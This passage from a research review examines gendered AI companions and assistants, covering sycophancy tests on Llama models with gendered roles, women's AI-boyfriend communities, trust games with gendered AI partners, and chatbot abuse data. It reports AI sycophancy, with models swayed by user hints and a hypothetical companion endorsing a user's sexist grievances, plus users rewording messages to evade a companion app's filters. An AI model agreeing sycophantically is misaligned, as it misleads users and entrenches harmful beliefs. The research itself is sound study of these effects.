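A model that gives Dianne all the weak words and Eric all the powerful ones scores 1, and one that divides both kinds evenly scores 0. Other versions of the test used words about abuse, or compared attractive with unattractive people. Larger models generally showed more bias. The largest Llama 3 model was most biased on the abuse lists when it played a woman. But on the submission lists, it was most biased when it had no role and least biased when it played a woman.

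In the emotion experiment, the user described abusive or controlling behaviour towards the model, such as getting upset because dinner wasn't ready, and the model chose an emotion in response. Earlier research had classed some of the options as stereotypically male (anger, pride) and others as stereotypically female (sympathy, guilt). Assigning the model a role changed its choices, but Grogan and colleagues found no significant evidence that it made them more stereotypical overall. In abusive situations, the model chose "female" emotions less often in female roles than without a role. Anger was an exception in the largest Llama 3 model, which chose it more often in male roles when the user described abuse, and more often chose distress in female and neutral roles.

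The sycophancy experiment is the closest to a test of obedience. The model had to say whether a situation was abusive or controlling, and the correct answer was always yes. Sometimes the user hinted at the right answer and sometimes at the wrong one. The more the model's accuracy depended on the hint, the more easily the user swayed it. Grogan and colleagues compared this with the model's behaviour without a role, and their formula simplifies to

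score = (change in accuracy with the role ÷ change in accuracy without a role) − 1.

Suppose a model without a role gets 90 per cent right after a correct hint and 80 per cent after a wrong one, a gap of 10 points. If the figures are 90 and 70 when it plays a husband, the gap is 20 points and the score is 1. A score of 0 means the role did not change the gap, and −1 means the user's hints had no effect on the model in that role.

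The researchers expected the female roles to be the most sycophantic. Every role made the Llama 3 models easier to sway, but male roles had the largest effect and female roles the smallest. The gap was largest for controlling behaviour, where a "husband" or "boyfriend" was especially likely to follow a hint if the user had the role of a woman or no role. The roles made Llama 2 harder to sway, but that result is less reliable because Llama 2 often refused to answer and the scores ignore refusals. One version left almost 90 per cent of the questions about abuse unanswered.

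These tests are weak evidence that AI husbands are more obedient than AI wives. The researchers usually ran each prompt only about three times, and because the score is a ratio, a small change can look large if the model hardly responded to hints in the first place. Agreeing with a hint in a multiple-choice question is also different from giving in to a partner over several weeks. Commercial companions add their own instructions and often use other models. Still, if a female role reliably made models submissive, these tests should have found some sign of it. Grogan and colleagues suggest that developers' attempts to remove bias may over-correct for some roles, which could explain why the female ones were less easily swayed.

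### What women ask of AI boyfriends

Research on AI romance has focused on men with AI girlfriends, although many users are women. Reilama cites web-traffic estimates that women made up 37 per cent of visitors to Replika's site in 2024 and 17 per cent of visitors to Nomi's. Lai and Cheon (2026) report in *Fast-food Intimacy* that most people who use AI for romance in China are women.

Huang, Zou and Huang (2025), in *He is my savior, my guiding light in the dark*, analysed 2,485 posts by women in a "Human-Machine Love" group on Douban, a Chinese site similar to Reddit. Many of the women shaped their AI boyfriends much as the men on Reddit shaped their girlfriends. One found the men around her too assertive and made her AI partner shy and gentle. Another told her partner every day that he should help whenever someone upset her, and after two weeks he was asking about her day and offering to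 write protest emails. In more than a third of the posts, women admired gentle, affectionate boyfriends, a type they called the "milky puppy".

Others wanted a "domineering CEO". One woman trained her companion to be assertive and to tell her that he wanted her body. He sounds dominant, but he is following her instructions, which she can change whenever she likes. Huang and colleagues call this "controllable submission". A researcher who rated only his style would classify him as dominant rather than obedient.

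Some of the boyfriends did resist. In about a tenth of the posts, women described companions they had set up as men for a heterosexual romance, but who then said they were attracted to men. A few women tried to correct this by repeatedly typing that the character was straight. One gave up when her companion insisted that he did not want to change, and wrote that she had come to think better of gay people. A software quirk probably caused the character's behavior, but her account suggests that a companion's refusal, like its compliance, can affect a user.

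A small group of women also said that habits from their AI relationships had carried over to human ones. One had taught her AI boyfriend to ask "What do you think?" before deciding anything, and six months later she noticed she was doing the same with a man she was dating. Others wrote that they had learned to refuse sex, or to stop putting a boyfriend's happiness before their own. Less encouragingly, one woman liked being able to ignore her companion's messages because he could not be hurt, and another had lost interest in ordinary romance.

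These stories show that carry-over is conceivable and what forms it might take, but not how common it is or whether the AI caused it. The women chose to join the group and to post, nobody observed their relationships, and someone who is already rethinking what she wants from men may be more likely to try an AI boyfriend. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the biased sample and the lack of long-term data.

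Lai and Cheon describe an AI boyfriend whom women found much harder to shape. In September 2024 the Chinese social app Soul introduced JiangYu, or "With-you", a ready-made character who publishes posts about his daily life. Lai and Cheon interviewed 16 users aged 19 to 38, most of them women, analysed his posts, and drew on Lai's diary of her own conversations with him. Users liked that he was always available and did not judge them. But he declared his love almost at once and used pet names from the first or second exchange. Many of the women found this inauthentic and improper, as they expected a relationship to develop gradually.

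With-you also forgot things, and Soul's moderation made sexual and political subjects risky. The women reminded him of earlier conversations, reworded messages to get past the filters and lowered their expectations. Lai and Cheon call this "repair work" and say it leaves the woman with the emotional labour, as many human relationships do. With-you is as romantically available as any AI girlfriend, but the women still had to work to keep the relationship going. Sixteen interviews can show that this problem exists, but not how common it is among Soul's users.

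Reilama makes the broadest claim about gender, arguing that companions take the submissive, feminine role whatever their official gender, while the user, man or woman, gets the dominant, masculine one. Her evidence comes from her own conversations with companions. She maintained relationships with two male companions for two to three months and put the same questions, in three rounds, to six characters on Replika and Nomi: two female, two male and two non-binary.

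Their answers were very similar. When she asked them to describe themselves in five words, five of the six used "empathetic" at some point, and the sixth said "compassionate". A well-known description of traditional American masculinity lists four traits, which are avoiding anything feminine, seeking status, hiding emotion and being aggressive. She found almost none of these in the male characters' answers. They talked about their insecurities, did not mind being mistaken for women and dreamed of helping people. The characters also agreed to nearly everything she proposed, though one, Xander, once declined to tell her his salary.

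Reilama does not separate the characters' style from their stance. The five-word descriptions show that the characters shared a warm, open style, but her stronger evidence that they were obedient is that they rarely refused her. That evidence is informal, because she did not systematically press them to accept something false or harmful. She also has to account for the companions doing the courting, which is traditionally a man's role. She argues that the apps let users feel desired without giving up any control.

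Companions' obedience seems to come mainly from how companies build and sell them, and male characters seem to be obedient too, though the evidence is still thin. A proper test would give Hannah and Daniel the same description, put both under the same pressure over many conversations and count how often each gives in. Grogan and colleagues came closest to this, but they tested models on their own rather than finished apps.

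Even if Hannah and Daniel proved equally obedient, users would meet female characters more often than male ones. Reilama found that one of the more sexual apps, Lollipop, had no male characters, and two others, Kupid and Candy, offered far fewer men than women. A heterosexual man who chooses an AI girlfriend will experience her obedience as a woman's, whatever caused it. If he learns anything from it about how a partner should behave, he is likely to apply it to women.

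## Do people treat a female-presenting AI as they treat women?

The worry about Hannah depends on a user responding to her at least partly as he would to a woman. Researchers have tested this by asking people how feminine a chatbot seems, having them play games for money against it, and counting the insults they send it. These studies measure the attitudes people apply to machines, but not whether the machines change people's attitudes.

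### What makes a chatbot seem feminine

Unlike Hannah, many chatbots have no woman's name or face. *A Cracked Mirror* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026) tested what people infer from text alone. In October 2026, 1,060 American adults each had five three-minute chats with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5, knowing they were talking to an AI. Before each chat, a hidden instruction placed the model on a seven-step scale from "very masculine" (0) to "very feminine" (6), without explaining how to behave. After the chat, the participant rated the model on the same scale.

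On average, the ratings followed the instructions but were less extreme. Models told to be "neither masculine nor feminine" scored 2.73, about a quarter of a point to the masculine side of the midpoint. This fits research cited by Cui and Yasseri, in which people were more likely to see ChatGPT as male than female because it does things like provide information and summarise text. But the difference was small, and a model told to be neutral may not write like one given no instruction about gender.

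The "feminine" models wrote longer replies, with words like "aww" and "sweetie", while the "masculine" ones were brief and direct. Some participants found the feminine style warm, while others found it infantilising. The masculine style struck people as either logical or rude. The subject of the conversation also affected how masculine or feminine a model seemed. One participant rated a "very feminine" model as slightly masculine because it knew about mixed martial arts, like the participant's husband or brother. Another thought an interest in football was masculine, then remembered that she had watched a game herself the day before.

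People can therefore see gender in a chatbot that has no name, face or voice, at least when a researcher asks them to look for it. An instruction about gender also changes how a model writes, so the simplest fair test keeps its behaviour the same and changes only its gender label.

### A game of trust

Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, tested this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to "go team" (cooperate) or "go solo" (defect). Their choices together determine the points. In July 2023 the researchers recruited 402 people in the United Kingdom, 223 women and 179 men, who played for points worth money.

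| | Partner goes team | Partner goes solo |
|---|---|---|
| **You go team** | 70 points each | You get fewer than 30, your partner gets 100 |
| **You go solo** | You get 100, your partner gets fewer than 30 | 30 points each |

A player earns more by going solo, whatever the partner does. But if both go solo, each gets 30 points, compared with 70 if both cooperate.

A player might go solo out of greed or out of fear that the partner will. To tell these motives apart, the researchers also asked participants to predict each partner's choice. They classed going solo as exploitation when the participant expected the partner to cooperate, and mostly interpreted it as distrust when the participant expected the partner to go solo too. The second category is less clear-cut because it also includes selfish players who assume that everyone else is selfish.

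Each participant played ten games, each against a new partner, so they couldn't build trust or take revenge. In eight of the games, a label described the partner as a human or an AI bot, and as male, female, non-binary or not identifying with a gender. Participants read that the bots had learned the game by watching humans and playing each other, and were then required to choose a gender. A computer actually picked every partner's move at random, even when the label said the partner was human, so the partners' behaviour can't explain the differences in results between labels.

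| Partner's label | Cooperation with humans | Cooperation with AI | Exploitation, as a share of solo choices (humans and AI combined) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 62.2% | 55.0% | 48.6% |
| Male | 39.1% | 40.3% | 18.4% |
| Non-binary | 52.5% | 47.5% | 44.8% |
| No gender | 49.0% | 48.5% | 36.7% |

Overall, participants cooperated about as often with AI (47.8 per cent) as with humans (50.7 per cent), but their reasons for going solo differed. Exploitation accounted for 41.1 per cent of solo choices against AI and 29.9 per cent of those against humans. Exploitation was most common against female AI. People cooperated significantly less with an AI than with a human only when the partner was labelled female. *Humans bring gender bias to interactions with AI* (2025), a press release from Karpus's university, LMU, emphasises that people exploited female-labelled AI even more than they exploited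 women.

The published percentages suggest that participants exploited female partners more often because they expected more of them to cooperate, not because they were more willing to take advantage of a cooperative woman than of a cooperative man. A player can only exploit a partner whom they expect to cooperate. With human and AI partners combined, participants predicted cooperation in about 73 per cent of games with female partners and 40 per cent of games with male ones. When they did predict it, they went solo about 28 per cent of the time, whether the partner was female or male.

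On this reading, the main stereotype is that women are cooperative and men are not. Bazazi and colleagues also found that people treated female, non-binary and genderless partners much alike, and male partners differently. The calculation combines AI and human partners, so female AI might still be an exception. Some participants may also have adjusted their predictions to justify their choices.

Participants' own gender also mattered. Women cooperated with humans and AI almost equally (52.9 and 51.9 per cent), while men cooperated less with AI (42.7 per cent) than with humans (47.9 per cent), because they exploited AI more. But there is little sign that men singled out female AI. Men cooperated in 54 per cent of games with human women and 48 per cent of games with female AI, and women's cooperation fell by a similar amount, from 69 to 61 per cent. The experiment did not measure sexism, so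 it can't show whether the men who exploited female AI were hostile to women.

### Whose advice people take

*Humans vs. AI or Women vs. AI?*, presented at the American Sociological Association's annual meeting in August 2026, reports two experiments with a different result. It draws on the theory that people associate men with higher status, expect them to be more competent and so defer to them more. In experiments based on this theory, participants typically answer a question, see a partner's answer and then decide whether to change their own. Researchers measure the partner's influence by how often participants change their answer after a disagreement.

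In the first experiment, participants worked on a decision-making task with a human or AI partner presented as male or female. They accepted less influence from women than from men, but accepted as much from both female and male AI as from men. The second experiment used two types of task and again found no difference in influence between female and male AI.

Earlier research had found such a gap. In an experiment described in the Institute for Gender and the Economy's *Are computers named James worth more than computers named Julie?*, participants valued computers called James much more highly than those called Julie. Cui and Yasseri also concluded that gender bias in how people see human managers extends to AI managers.

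Differences between the tasks may explain some of the disagreement. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, participants have to guess whether their partner will be considerate, while in an advice task they have to judge whether their partner is right. If people now assume that any AI is good at answering questions, they may carry over the stereotype that women are kind but not the stereotype that women are less competent. A manager who awards bonuses also exercises authority and can seem unfair in a way that a partner who only gives advice cannot.

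The measures also differ. Participants risk nothing by putting a price on a computer, but they can get an answer wrong by ignoring good advice. A third possible explanation is the strength of the gender cue. Bazazi and colleagues displayed the partner's gender in words and as an icon throughout each game, and every participant met all four genders within minutes. This invites people to compare the labels, and perhaps to guess the experiment's purpose. A single partner with a woman's name might have less effect. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would have to give the same people both tasks with the same cues.

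### Voices, mistakes and apologies

Two small German experiments fit the idea that people carry over stereotypes about warmth to voice assistants more readily than stereotypes about competence. In both, participants made eight requests, such as "What day is it?", to what they thought was a smart speaker in a box. The box played recorded answers in a male or female voice, and some of the answers were wrong or vague.

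Ernst and Herm-Stapelberg (2020), in *The Impact of Gender Stereotyping on the Perceived Likability of Virtual Assistants*, found that 49 participants rated the female voice as more likable, by 5.35 to 4.62 on a seven-point scale, a gap that chance alone would produce less than 1 per cent of the time. The evidence on competence is weaker. In *Gender Stereotyping's Influence on the Perceived Competence of Siri and Co*, the same researchers reported that the male voice seemed more competent, by 5.33 to 4.85. But only 23 students took part, nine of whom heard the male voice, and the researchers counted the result as significant (p = 0.091) by using a threshold of 10 per cent instead of the usual 5. Both experiments used the same two voices, so participants may simply have found that particular female voice pleasant.

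A third experiment, *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* (Mahmood and Huang, 2023), found the opposite on competence. In it, 21 women and 19 men in the United States ordered shopping from six assistants, which had feminine, masculine or ambiguous voices and neutral names such as Galaxy and Cloud. An experimenter secretly controlled what the assistants said. Each assistant misheard one item, for example "flower" for "flour", then corrected the mistake and either apologised or offered a $10 credit.

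Participants rated the feminine voice as slightly more competent than the masculine one (4.00 against 3.83 out of 5), but not significantly warmer. The difference in competence may have had little to do with gender, since the two voices came from different websites and the feminine one also sounded more human. Participants also heard the ambiguous voice as fairly masculine, rating it 3.93 on a scale from 1 (feminine) to 5 (masculine).

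Men talked over the assistant during its mistake in 19.8 per cent of trials, and women did so in 9.6 per cent. These men were less patient with the assistants in general, and the gender of the voice made no significant difference, so the result does not support the worry that men are ruder to artificial women.

Men did react more to apologies from feminine assistants, smiling, laughing, nodding or otherwise responding without words an average of 1.47 times per task, compared with 0.61 times for masculine ones. Mahmood and Huang describe this as a preference for apologetic feminine assistants. That is generous, because the count also included signs of confusion, such as shaking the head or throwing up the hands, and the men's ratings of the assistants showed no such preference. Still, the result resembles the earlier finding that men felt more in control with a female finance coach when she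 showed little initiative. Both studies suggest that men may respond to the combination of femininity and deference that Hannah offers, but neither shows that this response carries over to women.

### What hostile sexism adds

Most of these experiments compare men with women, although many men are not hostile to women and some women hold hostile beliefs about their own sex. Pinelli, Sarda and Bry (2023), in *How Can I Help You?*, measured sexism directly. Their French-speaking participants first completed a 12-item version of the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, which they thought belonged to a separate study. They then read about customers using a chatbot for various purposes and rated which gender would suit it, from 1 (male) to 5 (female). The chatbot had no name, face or stated gender.

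In the first study, 102 people each rated nine situations. They thought a more masculine chatbot suited stereotypically male situations, such as getting advice on savings, and a more feminine one suited stereotypically female situations, such as buying a beauty device. The average ratings were 2.67 and 3.42, with higher numbers meaning more feminine. In the second study, 271 people each rated just one situation, so they could not compare situations, and were told whether the customer was a man or a woman. The averages were closer, at 2.84 and 3.23, but the difference was still significant. The customer's gender made no difference.

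In both studies, the gap was wider among people with higher hostile sexism scores, but benevolent sexism had no such effect. This is surprising, since one might expect the preference for a female helper to come from people who idealise women. Pinelli and colleagues suggest that people feel less inhibited online, or that answering on behalf of an average customer made participants less careful to hide hostile views.

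The finding connects a measured attitude to women with a judgment about a machine, but the connection is weak. In the second study, the interaction between hostile sexism and the type of situation explained only about 2 per cent of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. Few participants can have been very hostile, as the average scores were 2.58 and 2.32 on a scale from 1 to 6. Participants also judged what would suit other people rather than choosing a chatbot for themselves. More hostile people seem to have stricter ideas about which jobs suit a female chatbot, but it does not follow that they would seek out an obedient girlfriend like Hannah. Using a chatbot could not have caused their hostility, since the researchers measured it first and nobody used one.

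### How often people abuse chatbots

The kind of abuse people send to some chatbots is the clearest sign, outside the laboratory, that they treat those chatbots as women. *ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021) collected real messages to three systems. Alana was a social chatbot with a female name and voice, available to Amazon customers in the United States through Alexa in 2017 and 2018. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist in typed conversations between 2002 and 2007. CarbonBot, which had no gender, tried to persuade Facebook Messenger users to buy carbon offsets for their flights.

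Eight gender studies students rated 6,837 messages on a scale from friendly to strongly abusive, with at least three of them rating each message. Of their ratings, 20 per cent were in the abusive range, which included mild rudeness. Sexual harassment was the most common type of abuse, at about 40 per cent, followed by sexism at 19 per cent and attacks on the system's intelligence at 12 per cent. The target was the chatbot in 92 per cent of cases, whereas much of the abuse in a comparable Twitter dataset was aimed at people or groups outside the conversation.

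For Alana and ELIZA, the researchers deliberately included extra conversations that were likely to contain abuse, so the 20 per cent figure does not mean that a fifth of all messages to chatbots are abusive. They found these conversations using lists of swear words and hate speech, and needed them to train software to detect abuse. They rated every message only for CarbonBot, where 6.7 per cent of the ratings classed a message as abusive. That rate comes from a single chatbot with an unusual purpose. Earlier research cited by Cercas Curry and colleagues put the share of abusive messages between 5 and 30 per cent, which suggests that it depends heavily on the system, its users and the definition of abuse.

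Sexism is particularly hard to define. The students agreed well on what counted as sexual harassment (0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) but less well on sexism (0.63), although they had similar backgrounds and the same training. Some considered all sexual harassment sexist, and others did not. Studies with different raters could therefore report quite different rates of sexism for the same conversations.

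Alana received significantly more sexual harassment and sexist abuse than the other two systems. Cercas Curry and colleagues point out that ELIZA also has a female-sounding name, so a name alone may not be enough to provoke such abuse. But the systems also differed in purpose, audience and decade, and only Alana spoke aloud, any of which could have affected what people said to it.

A 2012 study by Sheryl Brahnam and Antonella De Angeli, which Pinelli and colleagues summarise, made a more direct comparison. Sexual attention and negative stereotypes made up 18 per cent of conversation with female chatbots, 10 per cent with male ones and 2 per cent with chatbots of no gender. The figure UNESCO quoted for sexually explicit talk lacked this comparison. The study's results suggest that female chatbots attract more of this talk, but also that giving a chatbot any gender increases it, since the share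 was five times as high for male chatbots as for genderless ones. The chatbots in the study were much simpler than today's, and people may talk differently to a companion like Hannah, where sexual conversation can be part of the product.

Researchers can learn little about users by counting messages. A few persistent users could be responsible for most of the abuse, and some users may send abuse only to see how the chatbot replies. To learn whether people who harass a chatbot also harass women, researchers would have to follow individual users as well as count messages.

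## Does using a female or obedient AI change what people think of women?

The experiments described so far measured attitudes that people bring to a machine. To learn whether the machine changes those attitudes, researchers have to question participants about women, or give them a reaction-time test, after they use the AI. Few researchers have done this. Most of their experiments lasted minutes, and none used a companion like Hannah.

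### How it might happen

UNESCO's prediction depends on people linking things that regularly occur together. A man who tells a female voice to set timers, play songs and read out his messages is helped by what sounds like a woman many times a day, so "woman" and "helper" may come to mind together more easily. An implicit association test could detect that change.

Others worry that people become more comfortable with what they do often, which could include giving curt orders to an assistant that never objects, or insulting it. Live Science's *'The problem isn't just Siri or Alexa'* warns that routine abuse of assistants may "spill into offline behaviour". Ramona Vijeyarasa, quoted in InsideHook's *Are AI Agents Contributing to Gender Stereotypes?*, argues that female voices and deferential replies "create a permissive environment for gendered aggression". If practice has this effect, a man's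 conduct could change while his beliefs stay the same. He might snap at a waitress without thinking any less of women, and a questionnaire about sexism would not detect the change.

There is little evidence so far that using a female or obedient AI changes what people think of women. Lima and Morisseau cite a 2018 study in which people who abused robots were also more abusive in their tweets. Its researchers attributed this to antisocial people being rude to everyone, which points to existing traits more than to any influence from the robots. Lima and Morisseau also think it matters who is listening. A man alone with Alexa learns little about what other people accept, but if he insults it in front of friends, they may take the insult as a comment on women and his ease as a sign that such comments are normal. Most experiments test people alone, so they can't detect this effect.

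A third possibility is that companions change what people expect of a partner. After months with Hannah, who is always cheerful and available, a man may find ordinary disagreement unreasonable. One person Lai and Cheon interviewed about the AI boyfriend With-you said she unconsciously made comparisons with her real-life partner. A man who does the same might come to resent his girlfriend or women in general, or he might stop dating. The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory would detect only the resentment of women in general.

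### Female voices

The most direct test of association is to have people listen to a male or female assistant, then measure whether gender stereotypes come to mind more readily. *Gender stereotypes and voice assistants* (2023) reports two online experiments of this kind, with 140 and 397 participants. The researchers gave the assistant a male, female or ambiguous voice, and also looked at the topic of conversation and the participant's gender. The topic made no difference. The results suggested that the voice had a small effect, but they were mixed.

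Mixed results are what one would expect if the true effect is small, because experiments of this size would usually miss it. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

n = 15.7 ÷ d²

where d is the effect size and 15.7 reflects the usual 5 per cent threshold and an 80 per cent chance of detection. That gives the 390 or so people per group mentioned earlier for an effect of 0.2. Halving the effect to 0.1 quadruples the number, to about 1,570.

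The same formula gives the smallest effect an experiment can reliably detect. If the 397 participants were split evenly over three voices, each group had about 132 people, enough to detect an effect of about 0.35. For the 140 participants, the figure is about 0.58. If half of the 397 were men, a comparison of men alone would have only 66 per voice and could detect an effect of about 0.49. Ten minutes with a voice assistant probably wouldn't change people that much.

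Small effects can still matter when a product has hundreds of millions of users. Suppose 10 per cent of men score above a threshold for being very hostile to women, and scores follow a bell curve. If every man's score rose by 0.2 standard deviations, about 14 per cent would be above the threshold, and a rise of 0.1 would put almost 12 per cent above it. An experiment with 132 people per group would probably detect neither change, so a null result would not rule out an effect of either size.

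*Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistant Helpfulness*, a student poster by Garza, Henley and Long from the University of Texas at Tyler, describes an experiment with 62 people. Participants completed the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, the standard sexism questionnaire, and a scale of traditional attitudes to women. They then heard a recording of a male or female Siri giving them the answers to an imaginary trivia quiz, rated its performance and filled in both questionnaires again. The students expected the female voice to increase sexism, especially the benevolent kind, but found no significant difference between the voices in how much hostile or benevolent sexism changed.

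This is the right questionnaire, and asking people both before and after gives a small sample more statistical power. But only 18 of the participants were men, or about nine per voice. People who answer the same statements twice within minutes may remember their first answers and repeat them. The poster lists the result for traditional attitudes as non-significant too, but its F statistic of 6.338 would normally be significant (p ≈ 0.015). Either the number or the label is probably wrong, and since the poster gives no averages, readers can't tell which voice went with more traditional attitudes.

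### Chatbots that repeat a stereotype

Chatbots sometimes express opinions about women, which a female voice setting a timer does not. An agreeable AI companion may well endorse what its user says about women. How human a chatbot seems may affect whether people believe such statements.

*Anthropomorphic AI chatbots reinforce the credibility of a sexist stereotype* (Williams-Ceci, Minkowitz and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 2,065 American adults read a chatbot's response containing an unsupported sexist claim and judged how accurate the claim was. Some participants saw a chatbot with lifelike features. *Stereo-Typing* (2025) reports a related experiment with 990 people, in which the lifelike feature was an animation that made the chatbot appear to be typing, and the claim was that men are better than women at mathematics.

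Conservative women found the claim more accurate when the chatbot seemed lifelike. Liberal women and conservative men showed no such effect. The researchers speculate that the effect came from a combination of conservative women's political outlook, which made the claim more plausible to them, and the threat of hearing their own group belittled.

A later version of the research, *Humanlike AI Can Strengthen Women’s Belief in Sexist Stereotypes*, covers four experiments and 2,774 people and repeats the finding for conservative women. In the last experiment, the chatbot stated a different gender stereotype that liberals are more inclined to believe, and this time the lifelike features influenced liberal women indirectly. The features made the chatbot seem more human and trustworthy, and women who saw it that way believed it more. The experimenters assigned the features at random but could not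 assign the impressions, so the link between impressions and belief is only a correlation.

The result for men is only weakly reassuring, because the two experiments, even combined, could have missed a small effect on conservative men. If the 2,065 people had been split evenly by sex, political camp and chatbot version, each of the eight groups would have had about 258 members, enough to detect an effect of about 0.25 standard deviations but not a much smaller one. The men who were open to the claim may also have believed it already, in which case a typing animation could add nothing.

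These experiments are good evidence that a superficial design choice can make a sexist claim more credible to some people. They don't show that female or obedient characters have this effect, because the researchers varied how lifelike the chatbot was, and the sexism was in what it wrote. The obvious risk with Hannah is that a user complains that women are manipulative and she warmly agrees out of sycophancy, with a lifelike manner that makes the claim easier to believe. The chatbot didn't confirm anyone's existing grievance in these experiments, so they may underestimate the danger for men whose grievances are confirmed.

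### A robot that favours men

A machine can also convey a stereotype without words, by treating men and women differently. In *Implications of AI Bias in HRI*, Hitron, Morag and Erel (2023) asked 33 mixed-sex pairs of Israeli students to debate the regulation of television. A small robot with no face, voice or gender moderated. It communicated by turning towards whoever was allowed to speak and, at the end, towards the winner.

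The researchers had fixed its movements in advance. In a third of the debates, it gave the man two minutes and the woman 65 seconds, and declared him the winner. In another third, it favoured the woman by the same amount. In the rest, it gave them two minutes each and declared a tie. The debate took about three and a half minutes. The students then went to separate rooms to take an implicit association test, which measured how readily they linked men with leadership and women with support.

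| Robot's behaviour | Average time, stereotyped pairing | Average time, reversed pairing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured the man | 976 ms | 1,147 ms | 171 ms |
| No preference | 1,026 ms | 1,100 ms | 73 ms |
| Favoured the woman | 957 ms | 926 ms | −31 ms |

A larger difference in response times means a stronger stereotype. After a debate in which the robot favoured the man, students were much slower when leadership words shared a key with women's names than with men's. When it had favoured the woman, the usual stereotype disappeared. Only four of the 66 students attributed the robot's behaviour to bias, and all four had seen it favour the woman. Most of the students who had watched the robot cut one speaker's time almost in half called it fair or objective.

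Hitron and colleagues conclude that biased robots can dramatically affect how people think about gender, but 22 students per condition is a small sample for so strong a claim. The comparisons between the neutral robot and the two biased ones only just reached significance, at p = 0.04 and p = 0.05. The researchers also seem to have treated the students as 66 independent cases, although each pair took part in the same debate, and a particularly confident woman or nervous man would have affected both members' impressions. They did not test the students beforehand, so chance differences between the small groups could account for some of the gap between conditions.

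If the effect is real, it probably has little to do with the robot's persona, because the robot hardly had one. The students had just seen a real woman lose to a real man, or beat him, in front of an apparently neutral judge. A biased human referee might have had the same effect. Hannah's user doesn't see a contest like this, because there is usually no real woman in the conversation.

### Stereotyped pictures and suggestions

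The largest experiments on AI and implicit gender bias used pictures. In *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*, Sim, Brigham and colleagues started with an image generator, Stable Diffusion, that exaggerates stereotypes. When they asked it for 100 faces of software developers, software labelled only two as women, though women make up about 20 per cent of software developers in the United States.

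In three studies with a total of 1,881 Americans, the researchers asked participants to evaluate what they said was a new image generator. Participants picked prompts from a list, saw four pictures for each and counted how many looked like real photographs. Twelve prompts were occupations, half of them stereotypically male (such as physicist) and half stereotypically female (such as nurse). The researchers had made the pictures earlier, which let them control how many showed women. Participants in the comparison group saw only objects such as books and phones. Everyone then took the test of how strongly people link men with brilliance, where a higher score means a stronger stereotype.

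| Pictures | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.18 | – |
| Objects only | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| All four match the stereotype | 0.18 | – | – |
| At least three of four match | 0.15 | – | – |
| Two women, two men | 0.22 | – | 0.17 |
| All four contradict the stereotype | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Stereotyped pictures did not increase bias. Bias scores were slightly, but not significantly, lower than in the comparison group. When every picture matched the stereotype, the margin of error included an increase of up to about 0.16 standard deviations, so the study rules out a large immediate effect but not a small one. Sim and colleagues suggest that people already associate men with brilliance so strongly that seeing a few more pictures of male physicists makes no difference. They also cite a 2024 study in which stereotyped Google image results were associated with greater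 bias, so the question is still open even for pictures.

Pictures that contradicted the stereotype lowered the scores in the first study (d = 0.29). In the second study, they did so only when compared with people who had seen no pictures (d = 0.21, p = 0.049). The difference from people who had seen objects was 0.13 and not significant. In the third study, the effect disappeared. Sim and colleagues suggest that participants may have been tired of political news about diversity when that study ran in February 2025, but they thought of this explanation after seeing the result. Chance is a simpler explanation. The average effect across the three comparisons with the objects-only groups is about 0.11, and confirming an effect that small would take some 1,300 people per group, whereas these studies had about 170.

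In the second study, the contradicting pictures seemed to reduce women's bias but not men's, which is discouraging for those worried about men's attitudes. The difference between the sexes was not quite significant, however.

Participants' stated views of women barely changed. In the first study, the pictures had no significant effect on whether participants agreed that men are more likely to be geniuses. Sim and colleagues also included 12 items from the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory in the first two studies. The one notable result was that men who saw equal numbers of women and men scored higher on benevolent sexism. With so many comparisons, one such result is likely to occur by chance.

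People who used image generators more often also scored higher on hostile sexism, with a correlation of 0.21 in the second study. Frequency of use therefore accounts for less than 5 per cent of the variation in hostile sexism. Sim and colleagues take the correlation as a hint that repeated exposure may have long-term consequences. It could just as well arise because men, who scored higher on hostile sexism than women in the first study, use the generators more, or because some other trait is linked to both.

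Stereotypes may have more effect when people put them into their own words. In *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, Liu, Lee and Bai (2026) asked 672 Americans to evaluate two candidates for a financial analyst job, Jennifer and John. As the participants typed, an AI tool suggested ways to complete their phrases. The suggestions for John were always neutral, while those for Jennifer were neutral, stereotypically feminine ("supportive", "empathetic") or stereotypically masculine ("analytical", "ambitious").

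Participants used the suggestions, and their opinions shifted to match. On seven-point scales comparing the two candidates, the feminine suggestions moved ratings towards Jennifer by 0.35 points for warmth and away from her by 0.28 points for technical skill. The masculine suggestions made her seem less warm and friendly. Most people given these suggestions still said they would enjoy working with her more than with John, but her lead was smaller, with 126 choosing her compared with 149 given neutral suggestions and 158 given feminine ones.

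Decisions changed less. The share who would hire Jennifer ranged only from 40 per cent with feminine suggestions to 45 per cent with masculine ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Liu and colleagues also report that masculine suggestions eliminated the pay gap. With neutral suggestions, participants offered her $64,132 on average and John $65,116, a statistically significant difference. With masculine suggestions, the difference was no longer significant. But the gap could be about the same size in both groups even if it is significant in only one. To show that masculine suggestions narrowed it, the researchers would need to compare the two gaps directly.

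Participants could see their own evaluations while they rated the candidates, so they may have tried to make their ratings consistent with what they had written. They also judged only one fictional woman, Jennifer, and someone can call her unskilled without changing his mind about women in general. Even so, this is the clearest evidence that stereotyped AI output can affect how people judge a woman, and it suggests that what users say matters as well as what they see. Something similar happens when a man describes his ex-girlfriend to Hannah and Hannah supplies the adjectives.

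### From the chatbot to other people

Vocabulary, at least, does carry over from chatbots to human conversation. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) had 97 people answer customer complaints with the help of ChatGPT. A hidden instruction made the chatbot either warm and empathetic or formal. The warm version used "sorry" often and "regarding" rarely, and the formal version did the opposite. Each person then had a face-to-face interview of about five minutes with an experimenter who did not know which version they had used.

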